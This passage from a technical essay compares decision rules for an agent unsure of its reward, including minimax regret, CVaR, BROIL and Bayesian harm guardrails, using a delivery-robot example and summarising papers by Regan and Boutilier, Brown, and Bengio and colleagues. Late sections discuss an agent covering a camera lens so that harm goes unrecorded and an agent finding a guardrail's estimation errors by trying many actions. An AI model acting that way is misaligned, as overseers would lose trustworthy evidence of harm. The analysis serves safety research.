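This roughly measures how much reward is available under candidate $i$. For the delivery robot, replacing the integral with a sum over its three actions gives about 10 under A, 8 under B and 3 under C, almost exactly the best score available under each. Subtracting these values from the actions' scores gives approximately the regrets with the sign reversed, so the worst-case rule with this reference is close to minimax regret.

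In preliminary tests, the training reference performed best. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think this is because the test maps resembled the training maps, so the robot could usually find a path like those in training. They expect the right choice of reference to depend on the situation.

The results of those tests depended more on whether the robot found the worst candidate once for a whole path or again at each step. Suppose a path crosses two unfamiliar squares. One candidate scores them −5 and 5, and another scores them 5 and −5. The path totals 0 under both candidates, so its worst case is 0. Taking the worst candidate separately at each step gives −10, a total that neither candidate gives the path.

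The per-step version is therefore too pessimistic in principle, but was substantially more robust in the tests. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suspect this is because the robot plans with a limited sample of candidates. With the per-step version, the robot avoids lava if even one sampled candidate penalises it, and other candidates can supply the worst case for other terrain. With the per-path version, a single sampled candidate has to be the worst case for every type of terrain at once.

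### Minimax regret and what it guarantees

Minimax regret needs no reference point. Regan and Boutilier (2009), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, apply it when people can only give bounds on the rewards, for instance that an outcome is worth between 2 and 7. They represent a policy by a list $f$ of how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted, so that its value under reward $r$ is $r \cdot f$. For a set $\mathcal{R}$ of feasible rewards, they compute

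$$\delta = \min_f \max_g \max_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \; (r \cdot g - r \cdot f),$$

where $g$ is the policy used for comparison. No policy can then beat the chosen one by more than $\delta$ under any feasible reward.

This guarantee bears directly on the safety requirement. In a one-step choice like the delivery robot's, the loss against a safe default can't exceed the loss against the best action. If $\delta$ is below the limit $c$, the chosen action's loss therefore stays within the limit under every candidate. In the delivery example $\delta$ is 6 and the limit is 50. (Irreparable damage would need a separate check, unless the scores already reflect it.)

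When $\delta$ is above the limit, the rule can reject an available safe action. Suppose a second, faster route opens through the laboratory, scoring 120 under A, 100 under B and −300 under C. The largest regrets are now 110 for the old shortcut, 116 for the detour, 120 for waiting and 303 for the new route. The robot takes the old shortcut and ruins the experiment, although neither the shortcut nor the detour has changed. Minimax regret counts the 116 points the detour forgoes under A as worse than the damage under C. The safety requirement avoids this because it measures losses against a safe default instead of the best available action. Regan and Boutilier mention that Leonard Savage, the statistician who first suggested minimax regret, did not endorse it.

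Minimax regret also depends on how the candidates are scaled. If A's scores are 20 times larger, at 200, 80 and 0, the detour's regret under A is 120, which is greater than the shortcut's 103 under C, so the robot takes the shortcut. Averaging depends on scale too. Doubling C's scores lowers the shortcut's average to −1.2 and raises the detour's to 3.75, so the robot switches to the detour.

Brown and colleagues set the scale by a convention in which each sampled reward is rescaled so that its list of feature weights has length 1. A similar convention for the delivery robot would rescale each candidate's scores to span a range of 1. The detour's largest regret is then 0.625 and that of each alternative is 1, so minimax regret chooses the detour. Averaging, however, now favours the shortcut by 0.95 to 0.42, because rescaling removes the information that much more is at stake under C than under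 A or B. Rescaling also makes a catastrophe limit of 50 meaningless. Setting such a limit requires outside information about how bad the losses are.

### Computing the minimax regret policy

A planner can apply the worst-case rule by working backwards one step at a time. Doing the same with regret would allow a different worst reward at each step, which is too pessimistic for the same reason as in the path across two squares. Regan and Boutilier therefore keep the reward fixed over time and build up a list of rewards to guard against:

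1. They find the policy whose largest regret is smallest against the rewards on the current list. This is a linear program, a standard type of problem that computers solve quickly.
2. They search the whole feasible set for the reward under which that policy has the most regret.
3. If this regret is no greater than the value from the first step, the policy is optimal. Otherwise they add the new reward to the list and start again.

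The search in the second step takes a lot of computation because it needs a yes-or-no variable for every combination of state and action. In tests on random problems, the running time grew faster than the number of states, and Regan and Boutilier conclude that the exact method is feasible only for small problems. Allowing fractional values for those variables makes the search much faster, with an average error well under 10%, but the result is only a lower bound on the true minimax regret. A safety check needs an upper bound, since the true value could be 55 when the computed value is 45.

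Oh and Kim (2011), in *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs*, cite a proof by Xu and Mannor that the problem is NP-hard. The comparison policy $g$ only has to range over policies that are best for some feasible reward, but there can be as many of these as there are ways to assign an action to every state. With 10 states and 5 actions, that is almost 10 million.

Oh and Kim's algorithm divides the feasible rewards into regions where the same policy is best, and moves from each region to its neighbours. Its running time grows in proportion to the number of such policies. They tested an approximate version on problems with 64 states, 5 actions and four free reward parameters, which had about 10,700 such policies on average. It came within 5% of the minimax regret in 26 seconds, compared with 243 seconds for an earlier algorithm by Regan and Boutilier. These problems are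 tiny compared with those in robotics or language models.

Regan and Boutilier mainly wanted to use regret to decide which questions to ask people. Each question is whether the reward for some action in some state is at least $b$, and their method concentrates on rewards that affect either the chosen policy or the policy that beats it by the most. In 20 random problems with 10 states and 5 actions, fewer than 100 questions on average reduced the regret to zero, when the ranges of possible rewards still had 68% of their original total width. An agent can therefore be sure that a policy is best while still quite uncertain about the rewards. Throughout the questioning, policies from the worst-case rule did much worse under the true reward than policies chosen by regret.

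### Trading the average against the tail

CVaR lies between averaging and the worst-case rule. Over 100% of the probability it is the average, and as the fraction shrinks it approaches the worst case. For candidates with weights $p_i$ under which an action scores $x_i$,

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = \max_\sigma \left(\sigma - \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\sum_i p_i \max(0,\ \sigma - x_i)\right),$$

where $1-\alpha$ is the fraction in the tail. For the shortcut with a 10% tail, the best value of $\sigma$ is 8, and the formula gives $8 - 10 \times 0.05 \times 108 = -46$.

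Brown and colleagues' method, BROIL, maximises

$$\lambda \cdot \text{mean} + (1-\lambda) \cdot \text{CVaR}_\alpha,$$

where $\lambda$ runs from 0, which considers only the tail, to 1, which is ordinary averaging. With the numbers in the delivery example and a 10% tail, the robot takes the shortcut only if $\lambda$ is above about 0.996. Brown and colleagues let the user set $\lambda$ because the right amount of caution depends on the job. A self-driving car should treat a strange object in the road as a hazard, but a robot vacuum cleaner can afford to be more relaxed about a strange pattern on the floor.

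The formula for CVaR is a maximum over $\sigma$, so a planner can optimize $\sigma$ and the policy together in one linear program. With the candidate rewards already given, a laptop solved a 3,600-state grid in about 119 seconds. Inferring those rewards can take far longer because it usually requires solving a planning problem for every sample.

In one experiment, a factory chooses at each of four stages of a machine's life whether to replace parts or do nothing. Doing nothing has a low average cost but a small chance of a very high one, especially late in the machine's life. Brown and colleagues drew 2,000 candidate rewards and used a 1% tail. The best policy never replaced parts with $\lambda = 1$, but with $\lambda = 0$ it always replaced them in the last stage and sometimes in the two stages before. Intermediate values of $\lambda$ greatly improved the tail while lowering average reward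 only a little.

In the other main experiment, a robot sees one demonstration on a grid of white and red squares, in which the demonstrator stays on white and heads for the exit. This suggests that white is better than red, but not by how much. The demonstration also doesn't cover the top right corner, where the shortest way out crosses red. A robot that maximises the average reward takes this shortcut. With $\lambda = 0$ and a 5% tail, the robot still crosses one red square, because white squares may also have negative rewards and a long detour would cross many of them.

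Brown and colleagues' second version of BROIL avoids red squares completely at $\lambda = 0$. It replaces a policy's score under each candidate with its baseline regret, the difference between that score and the demonstrator's. Adding a constant to a candidate's reward no longer matters, because the constant cancels. The comparison also makes red squares riskier, since the demonstrator never entered one. Both versions produced better policies than an established worst-case method and a risk-neutral one. Brown and colleagues state that BROIL does not guarantee safety.

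### Catastrophes too unlikely for the tail

CVaR also fails to prevent catastrophe if the true reward's weight is small enough. If C's weight falls while A and B share the rest in the same proportion as before, averaging selects the shortcut once C's weight is below about 5.2%. CVaR at 10% can increase a candidate's influence by at most a factor of ten, so it still selects the shortcut when C's weight is below about 0.46%. With C at 0.4%, for instance, the shortcut averages 3.68 over its worst tenth, compared with 3 for the detour. A 1% tail would avoid the shortcut in this case, but not if C's weight were 0.04%. To choose the tail safely, the designer would need to know how little weight the true reward might have.

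*Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Javed, Brown and colleagues, 2021) extends BROIL to tasks with continuous movement and unknown dynamics, which a linear program can't handle. The method improves a policy gradually through trial runs. After each batch of runs, it scores them under every candidate reward function, then gives extra weight in the next adjustment to the candidates under which the policy currently does worst.

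One of their tests resembles the laboratory. A robot can reach its goal by crossing grey ground, which is worth 40 or 50 points under candidates with 70% of the weight but −500 under one with 5%. The average is 5, so averaging favours crossing. With a high $\lambda$ the robot went straight across, and with a low one it took a longer path that almost entirely avoided the grey ground. However, training became unstable near $\lambda = 0$, the most cautious setting, and the policy for $\lambda = 0$ was worse than the one for $\lambda = 0.2$ both on average and in the tail.

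In another test, the robot learned from three comparisons between demonstrations of picking up litter. It collected 8.4 pieces per run and spent 0.1 steps in a forbidden area, compared with 1.6 pieces and 1.2 steps for a robot that maximised the average reward. This comparison is somewhat biased in the method's favour, because Javed and colleagues report results for the value of $\lambda$ that worked best.

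### Caution measured in standard deviations

*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the standard-deviation rule. Its method, QVIRL, estimates a posterior over the long-run value of each action and derives the posterior over rewards from it. In a small gridworld, the agent knows the reward of every tile except one, for which its prior has a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 10. It sees one demonstration, which would make sense whether or not the unknown tile is worth crossing.

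The agent then has to choose between going through that tile and going round it. Under the mean reward, going through scores 8.0 and going round scores 5.2, so the agent goes through. Planning with the mean minus two standard deviations lowers the score for going through to 2.7, so the agent goes round. Each standard deviation subtracted lowers that score by about 2.65, so subtracting slightly more than one would have been enough to change the agent's choice.

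The weakness of this rule is that it penalises unusually high scores as well as unusually low ones. Suppose the delivery robot has a second detour that scores 4 under A, 3 under B and 103 under C. It is at least as good as the first detour under every candidate and far better under C. But its average is 8.6 and its standard deviation is about 21.7, so with a multiple of two the rule gives it −34.7. The robot would prefer the first detour, and even waiting, to the second detour. CVaR at 10% gives both detours 3, so it at least doesn't penalise the second for its high score under C.

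Bajgar and colleagues also compared averaging with CVaR on 100 random 64-state gridworlds. They scaled returns so that random behaviour scores 0 and the best policy for the true reward scores 100. When a slow but accurate method supplied the posterior, switching from averaging to CVaR raised the return over the worst 10% of the posterior from 59.9 to 62.1. With QVIRL's faster approximation, the switch raised this return only from 49.0 to 49.7. It also lowered the average return under the accurate posterior from 106.4 to 89.6 and the return under the true reward from 70.8 to 66.9. Both gains were smaller than the standard errors. Bajgar and colleagues suggest that QVIRL represents the tail of the posterior less accurately than its mean, which would be a serious limitation for CVaR because it depends on the tail.

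The best policy for the true reward also looked risky in this test. Its return over the worst 10% of the posterior was −4.1, because the demonstrations covered at most 25 of the 64 states and the policy did not avoid the rest. An agent using CVaR would therefore reject the policy people wanted, only because the agent had seen too little evidence.

### When every action has a candidate against it

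The worst-case rule and minimax regret ignore weights, so they don't neglect a candidate because its weight is small, but far-fetched candidates can also distort their choices. Under candidate D, the detour destroys something irreplaceable, so the shortcut scores 8, the detour −100 and waiting 0. Under the candidate in which the parcel is urgent medicine, waiting scores −100 and the other two actions score 5. If we add both to the existing candidates, every action has a worst score of −100, and the worst-case rule gives no reason to prefer any of them.

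Minimax regret still selects an action, the shortcut, but the choice is unreliable. The largest regrets are 103 for the shortcut, 105 for waiting and 108 for the detour, so the choice depends on differences of a few points between catastrophes. Candidates like these are easy to find because, for almost any unfamiliar action, a very broad class of reward functions contains one under which that action is catastrophic.

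If the robot chooses at random, picking each action with a probability of one third, its lowest expected score under any candidate rises from −100 to about −32. But it then has a one-in-three chance of causing a catastrophe if C, D or the medicine candidate is true. The rules compare policies by their expected score under each candidate, so they can allow a gamble that the safety requirement forbids. BROIL's most cautious policy for the factory also chose actions at random in two of the four stages.

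Posterior weights can break the tie. If D and the medicine candidate each have a weight of 0.1% and C keeps its 5%, CVaR at 10% scores the detour at about 2, waiting at −1 and the shortcut at −46, so the robot takes the detour. But D has very little influence on this choice, and if D is the true reward, the detour is catastrophic. The designer has to decide how much weight a candidate needs before it can rule out an action.

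Planners that use samples already have such a threshold, even if nobody chose it. In 50 independent samples from the posterior, a candidate with a weight of 5% appears at least once about 92% of the time, and one with a weight of 0.1% about 5% of the time. Drawing more samples makes the agent more likely to notice a rare catastrophe, but also brings in more candidates like D.

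## Blocking an action when one credible theory predicts harm

Candidate C should be able to keep the delivery robot out of the laboratory, but if every far-fetched candidate had the same power, the robot would never move. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) uses Bayes' theorem to work out how much weight a theory needs before its warning should count. The paper describes a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the available data equally well. One member has the correct theory, but nobody knows which one. If the committee averages its members' estimates of an action's risk, the majority can outweigh the correct member's warning. If it uses the highest estimate, it never underestimates the risk, because the correct estimate is among those it considers.

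Theories aren't equally plausible, so there must be a way to remove some from the committee without removing the correct one. Bengio and colleagues build their solution into a guardrail, which checks each action before it is taken and rejects it if the estimated risk is above a chosen limit.

### From candidate rewards to harm probabilities

In this framework, a theory assigns a probability to each possible observation and to harm from each action. Harm is a binary event that the designers define.

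A theory consists of a candidate reward and a model of how the evidence arises, such as Ramachandran and Amir's model of a noisy expert. We can then count an action as harmful if it is catastrophic under the theory's candidate reward, so the probability that the shortcut is harmful is 0 under A and B, and 1 under C. If the laboratory held an experiment on only three days in ten, and the robot couldn't tell which days, the probability under C would be 0.3.

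Using probabilities of harm avoids some of the problems with comparing scores. Adding a constant to all of A's scores changes nothing, and a large reward under A can't make up for a catastrophe under C. A guardrail also ignores what the robot gives up. In the example where minimax regret chose the old laboratory route, a guardrail would block both routes because C predicts harm. The scale of C's scores still matters, but only because it determines whether a loss counts as catastrophic.

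### Why the true theory keeps its weight

Let $w_t$ be the true theory's posterior weight after $t$ observations. If the next observation is $z$, Bayes' theorem gives

$$w_{t+1} = w_t\,\frac{p^*(z)}{m(z)},$$

where $p^*(z)$ is the probability of $z$ under the true theory, and $m(z)$ is its average probability across all the theories, using their current weights. The proof follows the inverse of the weight, $1/w_t$, which is large when the true theory has little weight. Because the true theory describes how the data arise, $z$ occurs with probability $p^*(z)$, and the expected inverse weight after the next observation is

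$$\sum_z p^*(z)\,\frac{1}{w_t}\,\frac{m(z)}{p^*(z)} = \frac{1}{w_t}\sum_z m(z) \le \frac{1}{w_t}.$$

The sum covers the observations possible under the true theory, and their average probabilities add up to at most 1, so the inverse weight does not grow in expectation.

Suppose C is true and has a weight of 0.05. The customer's next message will praise the robot's speed with probability 0.8 under A and B and 0.2 under C, so the weighted average probability of praise is 0.77. Praise would lower C's weight to about 0.013, and a message without praise would raise it to about 0.174. The inverses of these weights are 77 and 5.75. Under C, the expected inverse weight is 0.2 × 77 + 0.8 × 5.75 = 20, the same as before the message.

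By Ville's inequality (1939), a positive quantity that doesn't grow in expectation has at most a $\delta$ chance of ever reaching $1/\delta$ times its starting value. Bengio and colleagues compare the inverse weight to a share price. If the price had more than a 10% chance of rising tenfold, an investor could buy at the start, sell at that point and make a profit on average, which is impossible for a price that doesn't grow in expectation.

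If the true theory has prior probability $P^*$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ its weight never falls below $\delta P^*$. This bound covers every future step at once, as required by the word "ever" in the safety requirement.

This bound cannot be improved in general. Suppose a rival theory gives the first observation a probability of 100%, the true theory gives it 10%, and the two agree about everything afterwards. If the true theory starts with a weight of 0.05, there is a 10% chance that its weight drops to about 0.0052 after that observation and stays there.

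### The credible set

Bengio and colleagues rank the theories from heaviest to lightest. A theory belongs to the credible set if its weight is at least $\alpha$ times the combined weight of itself and every heavier theory:

$$w(i_n) \ge \alpha \sum_{m \le n} w(i_m),$$

where $i_n$ is the $n$-th heaviest theory. The combined weight is never more than 1, so every theory with a weight of at least $\alpha$ is in the set. If $\alpha < \delta P^*$, the true theory therefore stays in the set at every step with probability at least $1-\delta$. While it is there, for any action $a$,

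$$P(\text{harm} \mid a, \text{true theory}) \le \max_{i\,\in\,\text{credible set}} P(\text{harm} \mid a, i).$$

The guardrail rejects an action if the right-hand side is above the risk limit.

With weights of 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05, A is always in the credible set. B is in it if $\alpha$ is at most 0.35/0.95, or about 0.37, and C is in it only if $\alpha$ is at most 0.05. The weighted average of the three harm probabilities for the shortcut is 0.05, which is below a risk limit of 0.1. If C is in the set, the highest estimate is 1, so the guardrail blocks the shortcut.

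An $\alpha$ of 0.05 would be enough for the current weights, but an unlucky run of evidence could remove C from the set. If C's prior was 0.05 and the designers accept a 10% chance of removing it, $\alpha$ has to be below 0.005.

This comes close to the safety requirement. If the true theory's prior is above $\alpha/\delta$ and the agent takes $T$ actions under a risk limit of $\ell$, the chance of any harm is at most $\delta + T\ell$. In the delivery example, each candidate makes harm either certain or impossible, so any limit below 1 works and the bound is just $\delta$. When harm is uncertain, the limit has to be very small. Bengio and colleagues calculate that 25 actions with a 10% risk each would cause harm about 93% of the time.

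The choice of $\alpha$ also determines which far-fetched theories can block an action. If candidate D, under which the detour destroys something irreplaceable, has a weight of 0.1%, an $\alpha$ of 0.004 leaves it out of the set and the robot takes the detour. To be 98% sure of keeping C in the set, the designers have to set $\alpha$ below 0.001. The set then also includes D, which blocks the detour, so the robot can only wait.

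The set is always finite, even if there are infinitely many theories. When $\alpha$ is 0.005 and the heaviest theory has weight 0.6, a bound in the paper limits the set to 102 members.

### When two theories predict the same data

Bengio and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the probability of harm when observations are independent draws from a fixed distribution. If no two theories make the same predictions, the true theory's weight approaches 1, so it eventually becomes the heaviest and stays so. From then on, the guardrail can find the theory with the largest product of weight and harm probability, and use that theory's harm probability as its estimate. A lighter theory can have a larger product than the true one only if its harm probability is higher, so the estimate is never too low.

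Before that point, it can be. If A gave the shortcut a 9% chance of harm, A's product would be 0.60 × 0.09 = 0.054, which is higher than C's 0.05. The guardrail would then use A's estimate and allow the shortcut, because 0.09 is below the limit of 0.1.

That point never comes if the robot sees only buildings without experiments, where B and C predict identical evidence. The credible-set result still applies, because its proof requires only that the true theory's weight seldom falls far, not that it overtakes any other theory's. A theory with identical predictions can't reduce that weight. The result also holds when observations depend on earlier ones, as they do when an agent's actions affect what it sees next.

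Without either the independence assumption or a credible set, the bound is much weaker. Bengio and colleagues show that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the true harm probability is at most the largest product of weight and harm probability, divided by $\delta P^*$. If $\delta P^*$ is 0.005, an action with a one-in-a-thousand risk under A gets a bound of at least 0.60 × 0.001 / 0.005 = 0.12, so a guardrail with a limit of 0.1 would reject it. The bound can even exceed 1.

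### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a ten-armed bandit, a game in which an agent repeatedly chooses one of ten arms and receives a reward. Each arm had some of ten features, which the agent could see. A hidden list of ten zeros and ones determined which features counted towards the reward. An arm's mean reward was the number of its features that counted, and actual rewards varied around it with a standard deviation of 1. The agent began with equal weight on all 1,024 possible lists and updated the weights after every reward. It chose arms at random, favouring those with a high expected reward.

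Here the theories are candidate reward functions, and the harm is an explosion. If the reward from a single pull was above a threshold, the bandit exploded and the episode ended. The researchers set the threshold at about the best arm's mean reward in an average game, so the most attractive arms were also the most dangerous. An arm whose mean equals the threshold explodes half the time. They intended this to resemble cases where maximising what a user wants, such as profit, conflicts with safety. An episode lasted at most 25 steps, and also ended early if the guardrail rejected all ten arms.

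They compared four ways of estimating the risk, averaging the results over 10,000 episodes. One guardrail was given the true list, an unfair advantage. It allowed almost no explosions when the risk limit was strict, but many at a limit of 0.1, as expected from the 93% figure. Another guardrail averaged the harm probabilities over the posterior. It also prevented explosions at strict limits but allowed them frequently at looser ones, and it generally earned less than the guardrail with the true list.

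The results for the credible set depended heavily on $\alpha$. With $\alpha$ near 1, the guardrail rejected few actions and explosions were frequent. The agent earned more by taking these risks, but at a limit of 0.1 the explosions came so early that its reward began to fall. With $\alpha$ near 0, the guardrail rejected almost everything, even at loose limits, so there were few explosions and little reward. For values in between, the guardrail performed much like averaging, sometimes with fewer explosions and more reward and sometimes the reverse. The guardrail based on the largest product was about as conservative as a credible set with a small $\alpha$, although its assumptions didn't hold in this game.

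These results don't show much practical benefit from the credible set. Each list has a prior of 1/1,024, so keeping the true list in the set with 90% confidence requires $\alpha$ to be below about 0.0001, and the guardrail rejects nearly every action when $\alpha$ is that close to 0. The theorem guarantees nothing when $\alpha$ is above about 0.001.

The comparison also favors averaging. Each hidden list came from the agent's starting distribution, so the averaged risk estimates are right on average over many episodes. But the safety requirement applies to each possible list separately, even one that has very little weight because early rewards were misleading. Results averaged over all the lists can't show how often the agent fails on such a list.

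In another test, the agent chose arms at random, without guardrails or explosions. For larger values of $\alpha$, the credible set's estimate was at least as high as the true risk much more often than the theorem guarantees, but it usually underestimated the risk of actions with a 50% chance of causing an explosion. The good overall rate came from less dangerous actions, so a designer who looked only at that rate would be badly misled.

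### When the true theory is missing

The theorem gives no protection if the true theory has a prior probability of zero. Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a coin. Suppose the coin is fair, but an agent considers only two theories, that it lands heads 80% of the time or that it lands heads 20% of the time. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the first theory by four, and each tail divides them by four. After 100 flips, the chance that heads or tails is ahead by ten or more is better than one in three, and the agent then favours one false theory by at least a million to one. With more flips, it keeps switching between near-certainty in one theory and near-certainty in the other.

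A missing theory can also lead the agent to treat a harmful action as safe. If C isn't among the robot's candidates, B fits all the evidence from buildings without experiments, and no credible theory predicts harm from the shortcut. Bengio and colleagues note that, with independent data, the weight still concentrates on the theories that best match the true distribution of observations. These theories may predict harm very poorly even if they predict the observations very well.

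The linear candidates in the three-colour Lavaland failed in the same way. Including more theories might fix this, but it leaves less prior probability for each one, so $\alpha$ has to fall to keep the true theory in the set. Bengio and colleagues list overcaution first among their open problems. Some simple theories may fit any amount of data and still predict harm from harmless actions, and they have no bound on how much such theories would restrict the agent.

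### Recording harm

The agent also needs evidence about harm to weigh the theories, but the way it gets that evidence may not distinguish between them. Suppose a camera records whether the experiment in the laboratory is intact. One theory counts harm when the experiment is ruined, and another when the camera records that it is ruined. As long as the camera works, both theories predict the same data, so the ratio of their weights stays at its initial value.

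If the camera fails, the records match the theory about what the camera shows. The theory about what actually happens, which is the one the designers wanted, then tends to lose weight, perhaps dramatically. An agent could cause this deliberately by covering the lens.

The credible set offers some protection because it can include both theories. Bengio and colleagues show that if $\alpha$ is small enough, both are very likely to be in the set until the first failure. If the theory about actual harm also counts tampering with the camera as harmful, its prediction can block the first attempt. The guardrail has to block that attempt, because if the tampering succeeds, the evidence afterward would count against the theory that predicted harm.

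### Computing the estimate

With 1,024 lists, a computer can track every weight exactly. For theories about the real world, Bengio and colleagues expect to need neural networks to estimate the weights. They warn that estimating the credible set is much harder than estimating the posterior. The set must also be searched for the theory that predicts harm most strongly before the agent can act. A complete theory of the evidence may be too large to handle, so they suggest looking for bounds that need only partial explanations, like the stories people tell about what could go wrong.

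Estimation errors matter more when an agent is looking for actions that will pass. The exact bound holds for all actions at once, so searching through thousands of them can't defeat it, but an estimate lacks this guarantee. If a network misses one harmful action in 1,000 and its errors are independent, an agent that tries 5,000 harmful variations will get at least one past it with a probability above 99%. The agent will find the guardrail's mistakes even without intending to if it favours high-reward actions that pass and harmful actions tend to have high rewards, as in the exploding bandit.

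The guardrail also needs a safe fallback. In the bandit game, an agent that rejects every arm ends the episode and loses only reward. A robot carrying urgent medicine has no comparably safe way to stop. Bengio and colleagues suggest that a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour could reduce overcaution, as in Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent.

### Scientist AI

The following year, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed a much larger system called Scientist AI. It has no goals of its own and only answers questions with probabilities. Its world model generates theories that explain the data, and its inference machine, a neural network, uses those theories to estimate the probability of any answer to any question. One intended use is as a guardrail for other AI systems. Scientist AI estimates the probability that an action will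 cause harm, and the guardrail blocks the action if the estimate is above a limit.

The inference machine averages over theories, weighted by their posterior probability, instead of taking the highest estimate from a credible set. Bengio and colleagues recommend averaging because ordinary training can make a network settle on one of several equally good explanations. If two explanations fit equally well and one predicts harm, averaging gives a harm probability of 0.5, whereas an ordinary network might give 0. They conclude that such a system could reject an action that is dangerous under only some sufficiently plausible interpretations of its instructions.

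Averaging harm is safer than averaging reward because the benefits under A and B can't offset the harm under C, but the shortcut's average harm probability is still only 0.05, so only a limit below that would block it. The average is never less than the true theory's weight multiplied by its harm probability, so if that weight is at least 0.005, a limit of 0.0005 on the average keeps the true harm probability at or below 0.1. But the same limit would reject an action with a one-in-a-thousand risk of harm under every theory, which a credible-set guardrail with a limit of 0.1 would allow.

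The proposed prior makes this harder. A theory's prior probability halves with each additional bit needed to describe it. If C's clause about experiments adds 20 bits to B's description, C starts out about a million times less probable than B, so it adds less than one in a million to the average. Keeping C in a credible set with 90% confidence would require an $\alpha$ below one in ten million.

Bengio and colleagues point out that more computing power brings the inference machine closer to the exact posterior average, whereas they see current systems becoming more prone to deception as they get more of it. The extra computing power would reduce estimation errors but wouldn't help C, because the exact average for the shortcut is still 0.05.

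Training may also miss theories. Bengio and colleagues compare training to a visually impaired person using an altimeter to find all the mountains in the world, where height stands for a theory's probability. Unless the person visits every spot, they may miss a whole mountain. To partly address this, the researchers propose giving the system every existing human scientific theory, so that it at least considers those. The methods they plan to use had worked only on short theories in particular domains. The researchers also require the guardrail to be at least as capable as the AI it checks, so that the AI can't easily evade it.

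### Bounding the chance of a dangerous predictor

A successor paper, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), examines whether training could produce an inference machine that hides danger. It calls this network the Predictor. The training data mark most text as a claim somebody made, not as a fact, so that the Predictor explains people's goals and lies instead of imitating them. Training must also never reward the Predictor for what happens in the world after it answers.

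The new guardrail withholds an answer if releasing it, rather than withholding it, would raise the log-odds of harm by at least a set amount. The log-odds of a probability $p$ are $\ln\big(p/(1-p)\big)$. If the Predictor gives harm a probability of 0.0001 when the delivery robot waits and 0.05 when it takes the shortcut, the shortcut raises the log-odds by about 6.3. If the probability of harm from the shortcut were only 0.001, the log-odds would still rise by about 2.3.

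So a theory with little weight can have a large effect on this comparison when the default is very safe, but a much smaller one when the default is already risky. For example, adding an independent 5% risk to a 5% chance of harm brings the total to 9.75%, which raises the log-odds by only about 0.7. Bengio and colleagues assume that withholding an answer is the conservative choice and say that situations where it carries risk need separate analysis.

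The main theorem bounds the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor, meaning one that raises the log-odds of harm above a system-wide limit even when the guardrail is in use. The proof groups Predictors into bands with similar training error. For example, if at most one in a billion Predictors in any band is dangerous before training, and training multiplies that share by at most 1,000, then the chance of getting a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a million at every stage of training.

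The proof is short, and the result depends almost entirely on whether those two numbers are small. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can compute them directly. They argue that dangerous Predictors are rare because a major harm requires many coordinated errors. In their example, a chatbot damages the mental health of 100 users, which requires the Predictor to make an error at 100 critical turns in each conversation. If the errors were independent and each had a 1% chance, the chance of all 10,000 would be $10^{-20000}$.

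That number is only an illustration, as they say, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. Independence is doubtful here, since one blind spot about one kind of manipulation could produce all 10,000 errors. They also argue that training is unlikely to favour dangerous Predictors, because it contains no signal about the consequences of their answers. Searching for dangerous Predictors within a band could show that the first number is too large, but failing to find any wouldn't prove that it is small.

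For the delivery robot, the more serious difficulty is that the theorem measures danger by the exact posterior, not by the true theory. Bengio and colleagues require that some correct model of the world has a positive prior, but not that it has much weight after training. They assume that a guardrail using the exact posterior would keep the total risk acceptable, and leave open whether the data are good enough for the posterior to reflect the relevant hazards. The theorem does not cover honest, uncoordinated mistakes caused by too little data, such as the robot ruining the experiment because all its evidence came from buildings without one.

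The total risk needs a separate check even when every release passes its own. If 100 releases each raised the log-odds of harm by 0.05 and the increases added up, the odds would be about 148 times higher. Bengio and colleagues suggest dividing a fixed risk budget among the releases, but this works only if someone can establish how the increases combine.

They also leave the choice of harm event to the designers, and say that a definition that could withstand optimisation pressure would arguably already solve the alignment problem. Theirs can be less exact because only the guardrail uses it, and because the posterior can include several readings of a definition written in ordinary language. The guardrail averages over those readings, so one that correctly counts the experiment as precious can still be outweighed by the others. A designer could instead have the Predictor estimate the probability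 of harm under each credible reading, and have the guardrail use the highest estimate. That would restore the protection of the 2024 theorem if the estimates were accurate and the correct reading was among those considered.

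## Asking for help or abstaining

A guardrail can keep the delivery robot out of the laboratory, but the robot still won't know whether C is right. A learning agent usually finds out what an action is worth by trying it, but if C is right, trying the shortcut ruins the experiment.

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a small example of the problem. An agent has two actions. In one possible world, action $a$ yields a reward of 1 every round, while action $b$ leads to a trap where the reward is 0 forever. In the other, $a$ and $b$ swap roles. No algorithm does well in both worlds, because the agent can learn which one it is in only by risking the trap.

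Most theory avoids this problem by assuming there are no traps, or by dividing time into episodes. Some episodic work resets the agent after each episode. Other work judges the agent only on what it could still achieve from its current state, so an agent in a trap counts as performing perfectly. Kosoy points out that algorithms designed to learn well by this standard in sufficiently general environments eventually enter every trap they encounter.

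A mentor can show the agent what to do without the agent trying anything itself. The agent can also avoid a risk by taking a safe null action, such as waiting, but it learns nothing from doing so.

### The pessimistic agent

Cohen and Hutter's agent has a mentor and a set of world-models. Each model predicts rewards as well as observations, so two models can agree about how the world works and disagree about what earns reward. All rewards lie between 0 and 1. At each step the agent does the following:

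1. It ranks the models by posterior weight and keeps the heaviest ones until their combined weight exceeds a set share $\beta$.
2. It finds the policy whose lowest value across those models is highest, and calls that value $Y$.
3. It draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random, according to their posterior weights, and works out the value $X$ that the mentor would achieve in that world.
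4. It lets the mentor choose the action if $X$ exceeds $Y$ by more than a random positive amount, or if $Y$ is 0. Otherwise it follows its own policy.

If the random amount is uniform between 0 and 2, an agent with $X = 0.8$ and $Y = 0.3$ asks with probability 25%. When $Y$ rises to 0.75, that probability falls to 2.5%.

The main theorem concerns an event $E$ that has never happened, such as the robot walking through a room that holds an experiment. With probability at least

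$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{c_E\, w(\mu)},$$

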